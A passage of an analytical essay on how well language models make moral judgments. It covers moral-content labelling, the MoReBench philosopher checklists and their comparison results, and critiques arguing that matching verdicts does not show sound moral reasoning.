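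People may also have a stricter idea than models of what counts as moral content. Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert review selected posts where a model had found much more moral content than the annotators, and the expert mostly agreed with the model. In one example, a commenter asks whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". Claude Sonnet 4 detected care, fairness and authority in the comment, and no annotator had detected anything. The model's labels are reasonable, but one expert's review of selected posts can't show which threshold is right in general.

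The results are good evidence that these models can label moral language about as well as trained coders, and often better, if missing moral language is as bad as a false alarm. They don't support a claim about who judges moral questions better. A journalist, thanked in the acknowledgements, presented the work to the public in a French article with a headline about whether AI was better than humans on moral questions.

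Predicting how people judge acts is closer to moral judgment, and the results depend on the measure. In Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o predicted the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the real ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good or neutral acts as better. A correlation mostly shows whether a model puts acts in the right order, so it can be high even when most of the predicted ratings are wrong.

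### Checklists written by philosophers

*MoReBench* (2025) is the test that relies most on philosophers' own work. It has 1,000 dilemmas, each with a checklist of 10 to 30 weighted criteria. Zhu and Lazar refer to a single philosopher writing each checklist, so a score compares a model with one expert's list. They give no figure for how much two philosophers' checklists would overlap, so the model's score can't be compared with a measure of expert agreement.

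Zhu and Lazar mainly criticize the benchmark for giving models and philosophers different tasks. A philosopher lists everything that might matter, while a model writes an essay that has to leave things out. In June 2026 they published a comparison in which models wrote checklists too. For 100 dilemmas, an AI judge decided whether each of the philosopher's points appeared in the model's list.

| Model | Share of the philosopher's points in the model's checklist | Score for the model's written analysis |
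|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The last four models are small, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), yet three of them captured at least 83% of the philosophers' points. LLaMA 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the written analyses, however, every large model was at least 9 points ahead of every small one.

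Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models can identify most of the relevant considerations and differ mainly in how well they organise them. Another explanation is that the checklist test is easy. The judge counts a match whenever the underlying point is the same, so a list of broad considerations, such as everyone's interests and the long-term consequences, will match much of any philosopher's list. Scoring checklists that the models wrote for a different dilemma would help distinguish the two explanations. If those also captured most of the points, the 89% would be weak evidence that the models had identified what matters in the case in question.

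Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's checklist and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosopher's. They had chosen dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most to add. But 45% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, compared with 21% of the philosophers'. The philosophers' extra points were more often about consequences (36% against 15%). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' additions may not count as substantive moral considerations.

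GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique, and its own checklists scored highest. They had 4.4 unique points for each one that only the philosopher had, compared with 1.6 to 2.9 for the other models. GPT-5.4 may have written better checklists, or it may have been biased toward its own wording. Each point also had to count as unique on a separate measure of text similarity, which limits any such bias but doesn't rule it out.

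Zhu and Lazar's rewritten version of the benchmark barely separates small models from large ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, about the same as the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro (88.9) and higher than Claude Sonnet 4 (84.2). The rewritten version may therefore be too easy to measure expert-level reasoning.

Zhu and Lazar describe the models as matching or exceeding expert performance at identifying and weighing moral considerations. Their data support a narrower claim, that models of early 2026 can list most of what one philosopher thought relevant, along with other points. To compare the models with experts, a second philosopher would have to write a checklist for each dilemma. The models' 89% would be impressive if the second philosopher's list included 70% of the first one's points, but would be below expert performance if it included 95%.

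### Do acceptable answers show competence?

Some critics think that even a much better score would be the wrong kind of evidence. Haas and colleagues argue that current tests show at most moral performance, not the ability to base answers on appropriate reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reach a similar conclusion from a survey of 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' or experts' answers. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the standard.

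Snoswell and colleagues object to the reference standards themselves. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so an evaluator has to combine their views, and different methods give different answers. The combined view may also be incoherent. Suppose three ethicists agree that the nurse's silence is wrong if and only if two things are true: nurses have a duty to report mistakes, and that duty still applies when nobody was harmed. One ethicist accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. A majority then accepts each condition, but a majority also concludes that the silence was not wrong.

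| | Is there a duty to report? | Does it apply without harm? | Is the silence wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethicist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second ethicist | Yes | No | No |
| Third ethicist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each ethicist is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would score 100% while contradicting itself.

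Snoswell and colleagues would instead judge a model by whether it is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range and have adequate reasons, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. These are sensible minimum requirements for a moral adviser, but many ethicists would presumably meet them too, so meeting them would not show that a model is better than they are.

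Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, in which language models achieved "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. Rewording a case without changing anything morally important could reverse a model's verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, published in August 2026, found that more recent models' verdicts on 500 cases often matched the majority of human annotators. Even where they matched, the models put different weight on considerations such as harm, respect and promises. This difference does not necessarily make the models' reasons worse, and the annotators' reasons may not be the right standard.

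Zhu and Lazar reply most directly to the critics, although Lazar also co-wrote the survey and the experiments with new vignettes. They argue that the empirical evidence of poor reasoning is overstated. But they don't claim to show that models reach their verdicts for the right reasons, and they accept that a model could still fail in messier situations where nobody has set out the dilemma.

How much the critics' argument matters depends on the claim. Someone who claims only that a model gives better verdicts on a certain kind of case doesn't need to show why, provided the test cases are a fair sample of that kind. The model's reasons become important when the claim extends to cases unlike those in the test. A model that labels the nurse's silence wrong because the description contains the word "mistake" may score well on hospital vignettes and fail when a colleague describes the same events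 in an email.

The same standard should apply to people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers could presumably have given good reasons for their verdicts, but the verdicts still depended on wording and order. One way to test whether stated reasons matter is to change the fact that someone cites as decisive and see whether the verdict changes. None of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey examined whether models' justifications were the basis for their verdicts, and Kilov and colleagues did not test this for their philosophers either.
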